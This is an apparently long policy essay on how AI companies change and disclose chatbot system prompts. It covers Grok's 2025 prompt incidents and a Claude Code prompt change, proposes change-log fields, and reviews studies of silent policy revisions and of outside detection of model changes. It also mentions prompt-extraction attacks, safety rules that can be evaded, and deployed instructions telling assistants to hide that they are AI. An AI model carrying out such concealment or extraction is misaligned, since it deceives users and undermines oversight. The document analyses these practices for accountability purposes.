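A company could accept a limit on changing its rules, such as required review, tests or a waiting period. It could also accept a duty to disclose, which leaves it free to edit the rules but requires it to tell the public what it changed. After the May 2025 episode, xAI promised some of each, with stricter review of prompt edits, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports, and publication on GitHub. Neither obligation implies the other, since a company could review edits strictly without publishing them, or publish every edit while letting any engineer make one.

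### Should rules be hard to change?

xAI said that an employee added the February 2025 instruction to Grok's prompt without asking for confirmation, and that the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out. A rule that slowed every edit would have delayed the removal as well as the original change.

OpenAI relied on the same speed two months later when it edited GPT-4o's system prompt to curb the model's flattery, which Willison (2025) describes as a temporary fix. A rule requiring a week's public notice of any prompt edit would have delayed the company's quickest remedy.

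Review and testing take less time than a notice period, but they miss problems. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, on April 16, 2026. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. While later investigating complaints about quality, staff removed lines of the prompt to see what each one did and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The company now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt and plans to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

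A sensible limit would probably make companies slow to add new instructions but let them quickly return to a version they have already tested. Not every deletion should qualify for the faster process. According to Wyatt Walls, the July 2025 edit to Grok's prompt removed warnings about trusting X posts, so removing words can be as risky as adding them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) argues that companies should set clear test thresholds and meet them before release. The paper warns that because prompts are so easy to edit, companies will use them as a default fix and discover the failures only after release, when people are harmed by them.

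The need for emergency edits is a good argument against requiring advance notice, but a company can still disclose an urgent edit as soon as it makes it.

### Safeguards that anyone can read

The most serious reason for secrecy is security. Someone who knows the exact wording of a safety rule can look for requests it doesn't cover. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the prompts of 88 commercial products, calls confidentiality "partly legitimate" for this reason and because it protects design work.

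Security specialists are wary of relying on secrecy. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. The research that Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed found that attempts to extract prompts often succeeded across methods and models, although some defences reduced leakage. The hundreds of leaked prompts in public collections also suggest that prompts are hard to keep secret. Secrecy seems to keep the text from ordinary users more reliably than from people determined to misuse it.

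Still, leaks can be late or incomplete, so secrecy may protect a new safeguard for a while. Patsakis and colleagues used only text that was already public, but they reported totals by company to avoid spreading individual instructions that could help people evade a rule.

Of the 4,725 lines they found with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "IMPORTANT", only 56 concerned safety or harmful content, while 639 concerned the use of tools. Another 76 told the model to protect or conceal its own instructions. The count came from simple word searches and misses safety rules in calmer language, but it supports withholding a few sensitive passages more than withholding whole prompts. Anthropic has published safety rules for its apps since 2024, so it presumably considers the risk of publishing them tolerable.

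After the February episode, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin argued that users should be able to see Grok's instructions. In a since-deleted post quoted by The Independent, he wrote that he was "glad we're keeping the prompts open". He pointed to the episode itself, in which users found a bad instruction and xAI then removed it.

Secrecy also hides instructions that work against users. Lin and colleagues found at least one problematic instruction in 34 of the 88 products. A language model proposed passages to examine, trained annotators checked them, and an instruction counted as problematic only if three experts all agreed. One prompt told the assistant never to say it was an AI. Another told it to work a user's personal information into its answers without explanation. Protective instructions were far more common, with 2,346 labels compared with 74 for problematic ones, and most of the prompts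 came from collections that include unverified leaks, but users of those 34 products would still have had good reason to want to see the prompts.

### Prompts as commercial work

Companies spend weeks writing and testing a prompt, and a rival can copy a published one in seconds. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy also appeared in the prompt of another assistant, Cline. The sentence that introduces the assistant was identical except for the name. The comparison can't show who copied whom, or whether anyone copied without permission. For example, RooCode shares 54% of its sequences with Cline, but it is an open-source product built from Cline.

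Other rivals have similar instructions in different words. The prompts of two coding agents, Devin and Amp, scored 0.915 out of 1 for similarity of meaning but only 0.014 for shared wording. Companies may reach the same solutions independently, in which case keeping prompts secret protects them less than it seems to. Some may also have paraphrased leaked prompts.

The commercial argument for keeping prompts secret is strongest for a small business whose product is little more than a good prompt on someone else's model. It is weaker for OpenAI or Google, because a competitor with ChatGPT's prompt would still lack the model.

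### Too many edits to read

If a company publishes every edit, readers may miss the important ones. Anthropic's edits to the Claude Opus 5 prompt, for example, mixed spelling changes with new rules on elections. A company could publish only the important edits, but this assumes that it can recognise them.

The Claude Code line shows how hard it is to tell which changes are important. It looked like a rule about style and passed weeks of tests, so a list of important changes might well have left it out. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompt, so users who noticed worse code in those four days couldn't look there for a cause.

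Two other changes had affected the product that spring. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking, and on March 26 it introduced a bug that made Claude discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. The three changes reached different users at different times, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. A dated public list of all three would have let outsiders compare their complaints with the dates. The company had explained the March 4 change to users in the product, and reversed it on April 7 after they objected.

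It therefore seems safer to publish small edits too and mark the ones the company considers important. Readers can then skip spelling corrections and still check edits that the company might otherwise have left out as too minor.

### What 109 users wanted

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues asked users directly, recruiting them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to be adults who were fluent in English, had completed at least five earlier tasks on the site and had used a conversational AI. Of the 110 people who finished, the researchers excluded one who had answered in French. More than half of the remaining 109 came from the United Kingdom or the United States, about two-thirds had a university degree, and 44% used AI every day.

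Participants in the survey read an explanation of system prompts with real examples from Claude and Grok, then answered questions about the prompts' benefits and risks before saying whether they wanted transparency about them. Of the 109 participants, 68% said yes, 21% said it depended and 11% said no. Those who said it depended often mentioned sensitive tasks, such as medical or legal advice, or wanted an explanation when the AI refused a harmless request.

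Participants also took the case for secrecy seriously. Given a list of eight general arguments against openness, 73% accepted that openness could create security risks and 57% that it could help people misuse the system. At least 67 of the 109 participants must have accepted the security argument and still wanted some disclosure. They cared much less about harm to the provider. One participant granted that openness might be a problem for the company, "but that is no concern of mine".

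The 97 people who wanted at least some disclosure could choose several moments for it. First use was the most popular, at 60%, followed by system updates and the settings menu, at 55% each. For each moment they chose, they also picked a form:

| Preferred form | At a system update (53 people) | In the settings (53 people) | All moments (333 choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 17% | 47% | 27% |
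| Summary of the whole prompt | 15% | 15% | 23% |
| Notice of updates | 28% | 2% | 10% |
| Topics picked by the user at the time | 11% | 21% | 13% |
| Examples of the prompt's influence | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Other explanations or topic-based forms | 26% | 13% | 23% |

Neumann and colleagues describe the 27% for full prompts as a share of participants, but their detailed figures show it is a share of choices. People who wanted information by topic most often asked about safety and compliance or the quality of answers.

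When a system changes, more people wanted a notice than any other form of disclosure, but when they go looking in the settings, nearly half wanted the full text. A company could satisfy both groups by announcing each change briefly and linking to the complete wording. The researchers similarly suggest giving everyone a short guide to the prompt's priorities and putting the full details in the settings.

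The survey is weaker evidence for publishing every change. Lin and colleagues cite it as showing that nearly 90% of users "demand greater transparency", but that figure includes everyone who answered "it depends". Respondents didn't have to weigh transparency against drawbacks such as a slower repair or a weaker safeguard, and they couldn't choose delayed publication. The numbers were also small, with 15 people making up the 28% who preferred a notice at an update.

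The participants were paid, English-speaking and well educated, and only five were 65 or older, so they don't represent users in general. They responded to simple mock-ups of a chat window, so their answers don't show how many people would open a real notice, let alone read a prompt of several thousand words. The examples they saw beforehand included Grok's line about "politically incorrect" claims, which may have made some of them more suspicious.

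### Between secrecy and immediate publication

Summaries are the easiest form to read and can leave out sensitive details, but the company decides what goes into them. xAI could have accurately summarised its edit of July 6, 2025 as making Grok more willing to discuss controversial subjects, and this would have hidden the wording that alarmed people. OpenAI's notice about a more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant had the same weakness, since nobody outside the company could compare it with the prompt. Summaries are much more useful when the company also publishes the full prompt.

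Delayed publication gives the company the full benefit of secrecy for a fixed time. With a 30-day delay, rivals would see only old wording, and a new safeguard would have a month before everyone could study it. People studying a product's history would lose little. If OpenAI had released ChatGPT's April 2025 prompts a month late, the public could still have learned whether the line about matching the user's tone was new. The delay would hurt people using the chatbot in the meantime. Grok's February instruction lasted a few days at most and the May edit only hours, so both would have been removed before they were published.

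Another option is to show the full text only to regulators or auditors. Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors could issue a public certificate for a prompt that met the standard, and would write a report with advice on fixing one that failed. Europe's voluntary code for general-purpose AI already provides for giving the system prompt to evaluators, and US guidance lets companies show it to government buyers.

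Confidential review protects secrets well, but it is poorly suited to prompts that can change three times in a week, as one of Grok's did. Auditors would have to check each edit, which would delay fixes, or let the certificate go out of date. Good wording could also mislead them. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory results on how reliably such instructions control a model, so they warn that reading prompts without testing behaviour can give a "false sense of control". Members of the public who read the prompts face the same risk.

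Political instructions are also hard to judge because reasonable people disagree about them. Lin and colleagues' experts set aside 29 passages as risky but not clearly problematic, including instructions to avoid "woke" answers. In a confidential audit, a few specialists would decide whether such instructions were acceptable, and users couldn't examine their reasoning.

The remaining option is to announce every change immediately and publish the wording later. The notice could be one line giving the product and the time of the change. It wouldn't delay an emergency repair or reveal a safeguard, and it would give researchers a reason to compare the chatbot's answers before and after. Without the wording, though, a notice might cause needless alarm, or notices might become so routine that people ignored them. A company could also postpone publishing the wording indefinitely unless it had committed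 to a date.

This last arrangement gives up the least openness for the security it keeps, but most edits don't need the delay. A company could publish ordinary changes in full immediately and withhold only passages that would help someone evade a safeguard, marking where text is missing and setting a deadline for publishing it. The software that deploys prompts would have to issue the notice automatically, along the lines of what Willison recommended to xAI, because an employee who bypasses review is unlikely to announce the change.

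## What would a usable change log contain?

Someone who saves a strange answer from a chatbot should be able to look up which instructions the chatbot had at that minute and how they differed from the previous day's. Few companies' logs allow this. Eight of the nine AI providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined keep a changelog or release notes, but use them mostly to announce new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how individual models behave. Two providers flag changes that affect safety, and two publish the log in a format that software can read.

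### Which changes need an entry

Rules on AI often require companies to act on a "material" or "substantial" change without specifying how large a change that is. Abraham and Bucknall would replace these words with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies if a change moves the model's scores on a set of benchmarks past a threshold, significantly alters how it refuses a fixed set of safety questions, or gives it a dangerous ability it lacked before. The provider must then repeat the full safety evaluation.
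- A drift trigger applies if the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move further than a calibrated distance from earlier answers while the model's name stays the same. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies whenever the provider modifies a part of the service around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval or routing. The provider must log the modification within a fixed period.

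Editing a system prompt is a component change, so the provider would have to log it even if tests showed no effect. Tests can miss effects. The line that limited the length of Claude Code's answers in April 2026 had passed several weeks of testing, so on the evidence Anthropic had at the time, only the rule to log component changes would have required an entry.

A provider could avoid a threshold by splitting a large change into smaller ones. Suppose it must act when the share of harmful requests that its model refuses falls by five percentage points. Four edits that each lower the share by two points would lower it by eight in total, but none would cross the threshold. Requiring the provider to compare each edit with the last fully tested version, instead of the one just before, would close this gap.

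It is harder to stop a provider from tuning its model to test questions it already knows. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret, which they expect to reduce the problem but not end it. Even if the provider doesn't tune its model to the questions, they can be too narrow. A test that asked Grok single questions would probably have missed the fault of July 2025, which appeared in hostile threads.

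The component trigger has no threshold to game, but a provider could satisfy it with an entry that read only "system prompt updated", so its value depends on what an entry must contain.

### Nine fields and the failures behind them

Each field in the following log answers a failure at one of the companies.

| Field | What the company records | A failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Version | A new identifier whenever the text changes | Companies have replaced a file and kept its label |
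| Time in force | When the text went live and when it stopped | xAI never gave an end time for the edit of May 14, 2025 |
| Surfaces and share of users | The products and models affected, and the percentage of users or conversations | Users couldn't tell who was getting Grok 4.1 during its gradual release |
| Full text | The template, its settings and the finished prompt | Grok's public files lacked the eleven instructions of July 7 |
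| Difference | A marked comparison with the last version and a list of material changes | A rule's lower rank was easy to miss in OpenAI's October 2026 rewrite |
| Reason | The problem that the change should solve | Anthropic didn't say why it shortened its description of Fable's safeguards |
| Approver | The roles of the person who asked for the change and the person who approved it | "Unauthorized" left open who had wanted the May edit |
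| Tests | What the company tested, and the results before and after | xAI gave no figures for its repairs to Grok 4 |
| Reversal | When the company undid the change and which version it restored | News reports disagreed on what xAI restored on July 15 |

A version number is useful only if the company never reuses it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, the documents that set out how a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In nine cases, a developer had replaced a file with changed text under the same label or at the same web address. Two of these replacements made material changes. Two people could therefore have quoted the same version of a policy while reading different texts.

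The log should give times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), because reports on Grok's July edits sometimes differ by a day. It should record when each change took effect, not just when the file was committed, since a company may upload a file hours after its chatbot starts using it. If a change reaches users gradually, the log should also record when it reached everyone.

Anthropic's account of its Claude Code problems is a fairly good model for how a change log could record the surfaces affected. The company listed three affected products and said the API was not affected. It also listed the models affected by each change. The line on answer length affected three models, while the lower thinking setting and the bug affected two. It did not give the share of users who got each change, which would have been useful because Anthropic itself had trouble distinguishing the first complaints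 from the usual variation in feedback.

The same account shows why the log should include the whole prompt as well as the edited line. According to Anthropic, the line on answer length hurt code quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so an outsider who added that line to an older prompt might find no harm. If the prompt is a template with a few settings, the company can publish the finished prompt for every combination. If it has many settings, the company could publish the template and the program that fills it in, so readers can produce the version they need.

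Old versions also have to stay available. Zhu found that Anthropic keeps an itemised changelog for its Frontier Compliance Framework, a companion to its main safety policy, covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

Some passages may be too sensitive to publish immediately. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes publishing a system's design and general hazards but sharing the precise triggers of its defences, such as filter thresholds, only with trusted recipients. A cautious company might draw roughly the same line. It would be enough for the log to mark where a passage is withheld and give the date it will be released.

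The approver field can list roles instead of names. An entry such as "Engineer on the Grok team, approved by the head of engineering" gives readers the information they need without exposing an employee to harassment. The field should also identify whoever asked for the change, since the person who typed it may have had no say in the decision.

Companies often learn more about a change after publishing its entry. An honest entry for the Claude Code line would have recorded on April 16 that tests found no decline, and on April 20 that a wider set of tests had found one. The company should add the second result with its own date and leave the first in place. If it overwrote the first, readers would lose the evidence that the original tests had been too narrow.

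Reversing a change doesn't always reverse its effects. xAI removed the July instructions, but Grok 4 later picked up the name "MechaHitler" from the news coverage. The reversal field should therefore include any known after-effects.

### A sample history from software engineers

Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a "system card" for AI products that keeps a running record of hazards and repairs. In their invented example, users get dangerous medical advice from a health chatbot by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The engineers make a safety filter more sensitive to such questions and add a line to the system prompt that makes the chatbot defer to a medical professional.

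The version history then has three entries, here slightly shortened:

| Version | Date | Type | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | July 23, 2025 | Minor (safety enhancement) | Stronger safeguards against medical disinformation disguised as pop-culture questions |
| 1.2 | June 15, 2025 | Minor (performance tuning) | Parameters adjusted to reduce delays; "No safety components were affected" |
| 1.0 | February 1, 2025 | Major (initial release) | First public release |

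The entry for version 1.3 also lists the affected components and the hazard number, ASH-2025-0142. A similar number would be useful in a prompt change log because it would link several attempts to fix the same fault, such as the two rules against adopting Musk's beliefs that xAI added to Grok's prompts in July and November 2025.

The sample otherwise has too little detail to settle a dispute. It has no field for tests, approval or the share of users affected, and the link to the incident report is internal. It also skips from version 1.0 to 1.2, so a reader can't tell whether there was a 1.1. The entry for version 1.2, a change meant to reduce delays, is the least satisfactory. Anthropic's change of March 4, 2026 had the same aim, and users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Without test results, readers can't check a company's claim that such a change was minor.

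### What companies leave out of their own summaries

A company could fill in the difference field with a short summary instead of a marked comparison. Zhu measured how much readers would miss by relying on such summaries of changes to safety frameworks.

The study breaks each framework into commitments, which are statements that bind the developer to a practice. A change to a commitment is material if it alters at least one of six things: its scope, the threshold or event that triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" is material. Dropping an item from a list is material if the list begins with "including", because such a list defines what the rule covers, but not if it begins with "for example".

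For every material change, Zhu asked whether someone who had read only the developer's own account of the revision would know about it. A change is announced if the account identifies it and its direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying what happened to it, and silent otherwise.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. If M is the number of material changes, S the number of silent ones and P the number of partially announced ones, then

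strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

Suppose a company makes ten changes to its chatbot's rules, of which two only correct spelling and eight are material. Its announcement says clearly that it has tightened the rules on medical doses, on links and on children's accounts. It also says it has "updated the guidance on elections", but not that it relaxed two rules. It doesn't mention the other three changes. The strict rate is (3 + 2) / 8, or 62.5%, and the lenient rate is 3 / 8, or 37.5%. The difference of 25 percentage points comes from the two election rules, because a reader would know to look for those changes but could not describe them.

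Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. In four of the pairs, all from xAI, the developer had published no account of the revision, so the rate of silent changes is undefined. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent under the strict standard and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48% for a Google DeepMind revision to 86% for Microsoft's.

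Some of the accounts were misleading as well as incomplete. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of AI research. It replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which contains no number, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI had committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version made this discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

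Developers disclosed changes that strengthened a commitment more often than changes that weakened one. Excluding newly added commitments, 75% of the material changes across all twelve pairs weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Where the developer had published an account, 70% of these changes were silent under the strict standard (130 of 187), compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment (28 of 54). The gap ran in this direction in seven of the eight pairs. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may be keener to describe the new safeguards they have worked on, though readers are misled to the same extent either way.

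Longer accounts were not much more complete. Narrative announcements omitted 70% of material changes and itemised changelogs omitted 61%, but with only eight pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit a smaller share of changes, and this relationship was stronger than the one with word count.

The best remedy was a redline, a copy of the text with every insertion and deletion marked. Zhu found five material changes in one Anthropic revision that came with a redline, and all five were visible in it. A reader with only the two written summaries that Anthropic published alongside it would have missed two of them. But a redline gives a spelling correction the same prominence as a reversed rule, and in two of the five cases it didn't make clear whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker. The difference field therefore needs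 both the marked comparison and a list of material changes with the direction of each. Software can produce the comparison, so the company can't accidentally leave anything out of it, and readers can check the list against it.

Readers often have to compare prompt versions themselves. Willison, for example, had an AI programming tool split Anthropic's prompt page into separate files so that GitHub could display the differences.

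#### How far to trust the 64%

An AI model, Claude, did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed part of it by hand. Other Claude models checked the coding, but Zhu was the only human coder. Zhu also wrote the coding rules and knew which result would support the paper's argument. Anthropic's position is a little awkward too, since it makes the model and is one of the developers under study, although the results were not especially favorable to its revisions.

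Two models that recoded a sample of fifty cases agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed with Zhu much less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, mostly because they separated the first two categories differently. The strict rate depends on that distinction. On the sample, the models' coding gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's. The lenient rate also has a weakness, because Zhu moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced while rechecking disputed cases.

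The result also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a whole section counts as one unit, the strict rate drops to 49%. The general finding that companies' summaries omit a great deal still holds, but "about half to two-thirds" is a safer description than 64%.

The study is evidence about system prompts only by analogy. Developers revise their safety frameworks months apart and usually explain the changes at some length, but they may edit a prompt three times in a week without explanation. Most of a prompt concerns tools and formats, and it is often unclear whether an edit has weakened or strengthened an instruction. For instance, permission to be "politically incorrect" loosens one standard but might be meant to serve another.

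Nobody appears to have calculated a silent revision rate for prompts. Calculating one would be impossible for most companies' prompts, because it requires the complete text before and after a revision. Anthropic's published prompts and the editions of OpenAI's Model Spec would be the natural places to start.

### Emergency edits and old text that returns

When OpenAI edited GPT-4o's prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025, nobody could reasonably have expected a complete log entry beforehand. Software could still have recorded the version, time, product and text without delaying the fix, and the engineer would have needed to add only a few words, such as "reduces flattery; tests to follow". A company could then take two or three days to complete the remaining fields and have a second person approve the edit.

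If nobody approves an emergency edit in time, it seems better to alert someone more senior and show the entry publicly as overdue than to let the edit expire automatically. Expiry could do harm by bringing back the problem the edit fixed.

Grok's change of July 7 is harder to log because an update to other software added the old instructions and nobody edited the prompt file. The log therefore has to record changes to the finished prompt. Before releasing any software that can affect the prompt, the company would assemble it for a fixed set of test conversations, compare the results with those from the previous release, and log any difference. The company can compare every possible prompt if there are only a handful of on/off settings, but twenty settings allow more than a million combinations. It would then have to test the common ones and a random sample of the rest, and it could miss an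 instruction that appears only under a rare combination.

If the added text is old, the entry should record which version last contained it, and when and why the company retired it. This would have helped in July, when it was unclear why instructions that xAI had apparently used before suddenly had such bad results. Companies can also delete retired instructions from the live software so that no one can switch them back on by accident. The repository keeps a copy anyway.

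### An entry for July 7, 2025

If someone filled in the log today, it would contain this information, most of which comes from xAI's July 12 statement, as reprinted on *Groks instructies*.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Unknown |
| Time in force | About 06:00 to 22:13 UTC on July 8 (from 11 PM on July 7 to 3:13 PM on July 8, Pacific time), when xAI disabled the bot |
| Surfaces | The reply bot on X; no other service, according to xAI |
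| Share of users | Unknown |
| Full text | Eleven added instructions, published on July 12; the rest of the finished prompt and its settings are unknown |
| Difference | Eleven instructions added; whether the update also removed or moved anything is unknown |
| Earlier use of the text | At least one of the instructions was in the prompt published in May 2025; other dates unknown |
| Reason | Unknown; xAI called the addition unintended but did not say what the update was for |
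| Requested and approved by | Unknown |
| Tests before release | Unknown for this update |
| Tests afterwards | xAI removed instructions to find the harmful ones, blamed three, and simulated the threads concerned; results unpublished |
| Reversal | xAI deleted the added instructions and restructured the system; exact time unknown |

The bot posted nothing for several days. Gold reported in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI restored the bot's account on Saturday, July 12, as it published the explanation.

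The text field isn't quite reliable, although it looks like the best documented one. In the reprint, one of the added instructions reads "You tell like it is", but it reads "You tell it like it is" further down, among the lines that xAI blamed. xAI also puts the words "follow the tone and context" in quotation marks, although none of the eleven instructions contains them. These are probably slips by whoever wrote or copied the statement. Anyone who wanted to repeat xAI's tests would have to guess which wording the model received, unless they had a log that copied the text directly from the running system.

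xAI also did not say how many replies were affected, which is a more important omission. Members of both houses of Congress wrote in a letter published by the U.S. Senate that Grok repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times within an hour, which suggests the problem was far larger than the handful of posts that became famous.

The letter also shows how easily people confuse unlisted changes. The lawmakers wrote to Musk on July 21, nine days after xAI's explanation, and asked what tests had preceded the update "released on July 4". Musk announced an improved Grok that day, but the prompt edit came on July 6 and the software update on July 7. If a log had listed each change separately, the lawmakers could have asked about the right one.

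An automatic log would have recorded the change on the night of July 7, with the time, the surface and the eleven added lines. The fields for reason and tests would have been empty, which would itself have been a warning.

xAI's handling of the edit on July 15 came much closer to a usable entry, since the company published its reasons along with the new wording, as Willison (2025) showed at the time. Even there, it did not say who had approved the change.

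### The procedure behind the log

The quality of a change log is limited by the process that produces it. The usual safeguards are review by a second person, tests before release, a gradual rollout and automatic publication. The Grok and Claude cases show the limits of each.

The second reader should have the authority to refuse a change and should see its full effect. By xAI's account, the employee who added the February 2025 instruction to Grok's prompt had not asked anyone at the company for confirmation. Reviewers can also miss faults. A bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning got past several human and automated code reviews, a range of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product, and then took over a week to find. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug if it was also given the other code involved, but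 Opus 4.6 did not.

A reviewer of prompt changes also needs context. Someone who looked only at the code of xAI's July update may have seen nothing alarming. Comparing the finished prompts from before and after the update would have given them a much better chance of spotting the problem, because the eleven new lines would have stood out.

Tests should resemble the setting where the chatbot will be used. xAI said it normally tests the X bot's prompt against the range of people who use X, which is the right idea, but it described this as part of connecting a new model. A company should run such tests for every change to the finished prompt and include the conversations that caused earlier incidents. It can also look for harmful instructions before release by removing lines one at a time. xAI and Anthropic both found the harmful lines this way, but only after users had complained.

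A gradual release limits the damage from problems that tests miss. A company first gives the change to a small share of users and waits, sometimes for a set "soak period", before releasing it more widely. Anthropic's new controls for Claude Code include soak periods. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact public version instead of one for testing new features.

Testing a change on a small share of a public bot's replies can make problems harder to recognize. If xAI had started with 1% of replies on July 7, the trope that Grok repeated 100 times in an hour might have appeared about once. Far fewer people would have seen it, but xAI could also have taken it for an isolated error. Staff would have to read the trial group's replies closely rather than wait for complaints.

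Publishing the log entry should be part of the release. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that the software that builds and deploys an AI product should also generate its system card, check that every required field is present, and add a digital signature. Rules in the same software could block a release if, for example, a known hazard has no recorded status. A similar rule for prompts would keep the system from running any prompt that has no public log entry.

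Somebody with enough access could still insert instructions at a point the software doesn't check, which is roughly what happened by accident in July. The procedure makes the log much more likely to be accurate, but outsiders would need another way to confirm that.

### Does this bind the owner?

In May 2025, xAI promised that its employees would be unable to change Grok's prompt without review, but it made no such promise about its owner. In July, the lawmakers asked what checks the company had introduced. In its statement that month, xAI mentioned additional monitoring and "pre-release processes" but did not describe them.

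Musk's complaints have repeatedly preceded changes to Grok's answers. In one case reported by WUSF (2025), a user asked Grok for the greatest threat to Western civilization, and its answer was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk, displeased, said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to "low fertility rates", a long-standing concern of his. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times analysis, reports that xAI made some changes in direct response to Musk's objections.

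A second reader would probably not have prevented these changes. A reviewer who works for the owner can point out a mistake but can hardly refuse an edit the owner wants, so the edit would go through with proper authorization. Staff objections may have little force either. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports on a lawsuit against Musk and his companies in which the state alleges that staff warnings about Grok went unheeded. Review could restrain an owner only if the reviewers answered to someone else, such as a board that the owner doesn't control.

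Disclosure requires less of the people involved, because an owner could still order any change. The log would show the change, perhaps as "requested by the chief executive, approved by the engineer on duty, no tests". Employees might also find it easier to object to an instruction if they could point out that the public would read it the same evening.

The owner can order the engineers to falsify the log or turn it off. To falsify it, several people have to cooperate, and any of them might talk. Turning it off is easier, but everyone can see that the entries have stopped, as they did with Grok's public prompts. Critics can then ask about the gap, although the company doesn't have to answer.

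## Can outsiders check that the published rules are the ones in use?

On July 8, 2025, Grok's bot on X was following eleven instructions that were missing from the public copy of its prompt. Outsiders could read the bot's posts and the public copy, but they couldn't tell whether the copy was complete. Outsiders can look for signs of such a mismatch in a chatbot's answers without the company's help. A company can also provide evidence linking its chatbot's replies to a particular prompt. Researchers have designed several ways to do this, but the large AI companies have made very little use of them.

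### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can monitor a chatbot for changes by asking it a fixed set of questions many times, repeating them later, and testing whether chance alone could explain the difference between the two batches of answers. Kröger and Barkett used a similar method on political and religious prompts.

The number of answers needed depends mostly on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose that a bot repeats an antisemitic trope in 1% of its replies to hostile threads, and an edit raises this to 3%. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the usual formula for the number of answers from each version is

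n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real change. For rates of 1% and 3%, the researcher needs 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 760 answers per version. If both rates were ten times lower, the researcher would need about 7,800. Blunt edits are much easier to catch, since about ten answers would reveal a rise from 1% to 50%.

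Whether outsiders detect a change depends on when they ask as much as on how many questions they ask. xAI's July update was live for about 16 hours, so someone who asked the bot one question a day, at a random time, would have had about a two in three chance of asking while it was live. For an edit that lasted six hours, the chance would be one in four. Even a question asked during that time would probably miss behaviour that appears in only 3% of answers.

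A researcher can collect the baseline in advance but must collect the new batch while the change is in effect. If the researcher spread 760 questions over a day, about 32 an hour, a 16-hour change would end before the batch was complete. To finish within two hours, soon enough to warn anyone, the researcher would have to ask 380 questions an hour.

### Cheaper alarms

Looking for any change at all takes less effort than measuring one rare behaviour. Most research on detecting changes concerns providers that might secretly sell a cheaper version of a model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the text of the answers often isn't enough to detect a substitution. Classifiers used to distinguish a model's answers from those of a compressed copy were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Model equality testing, a statistical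 comparison of whole batches of answers, worked on some larger models but failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy.

That failure would also make it hard to notice a gradual release, in which most users still get the old version. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a newer method that looks for individual replies the claimed model would be unlikely to write. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 services that were running the claimed model. However, the tester has to run the claimed model to score the replies, which outsiders can't do with a closed model such as Claude.

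Before a model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some APIs return some of these probabilities along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a model the single letter "x", requested one token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, but their averages shift when the model's weights change, even after a single step of further training. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned such probabilities, though all the xAI models there did.

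A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the text a model returns. The method searches for prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. At the least random setting, a model normally starts its answer with the same token every time, but with these prompts it switches between the two. A tiny change to the model can make one token clearly more likely, so the other stops appearing. The researchers found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial services.

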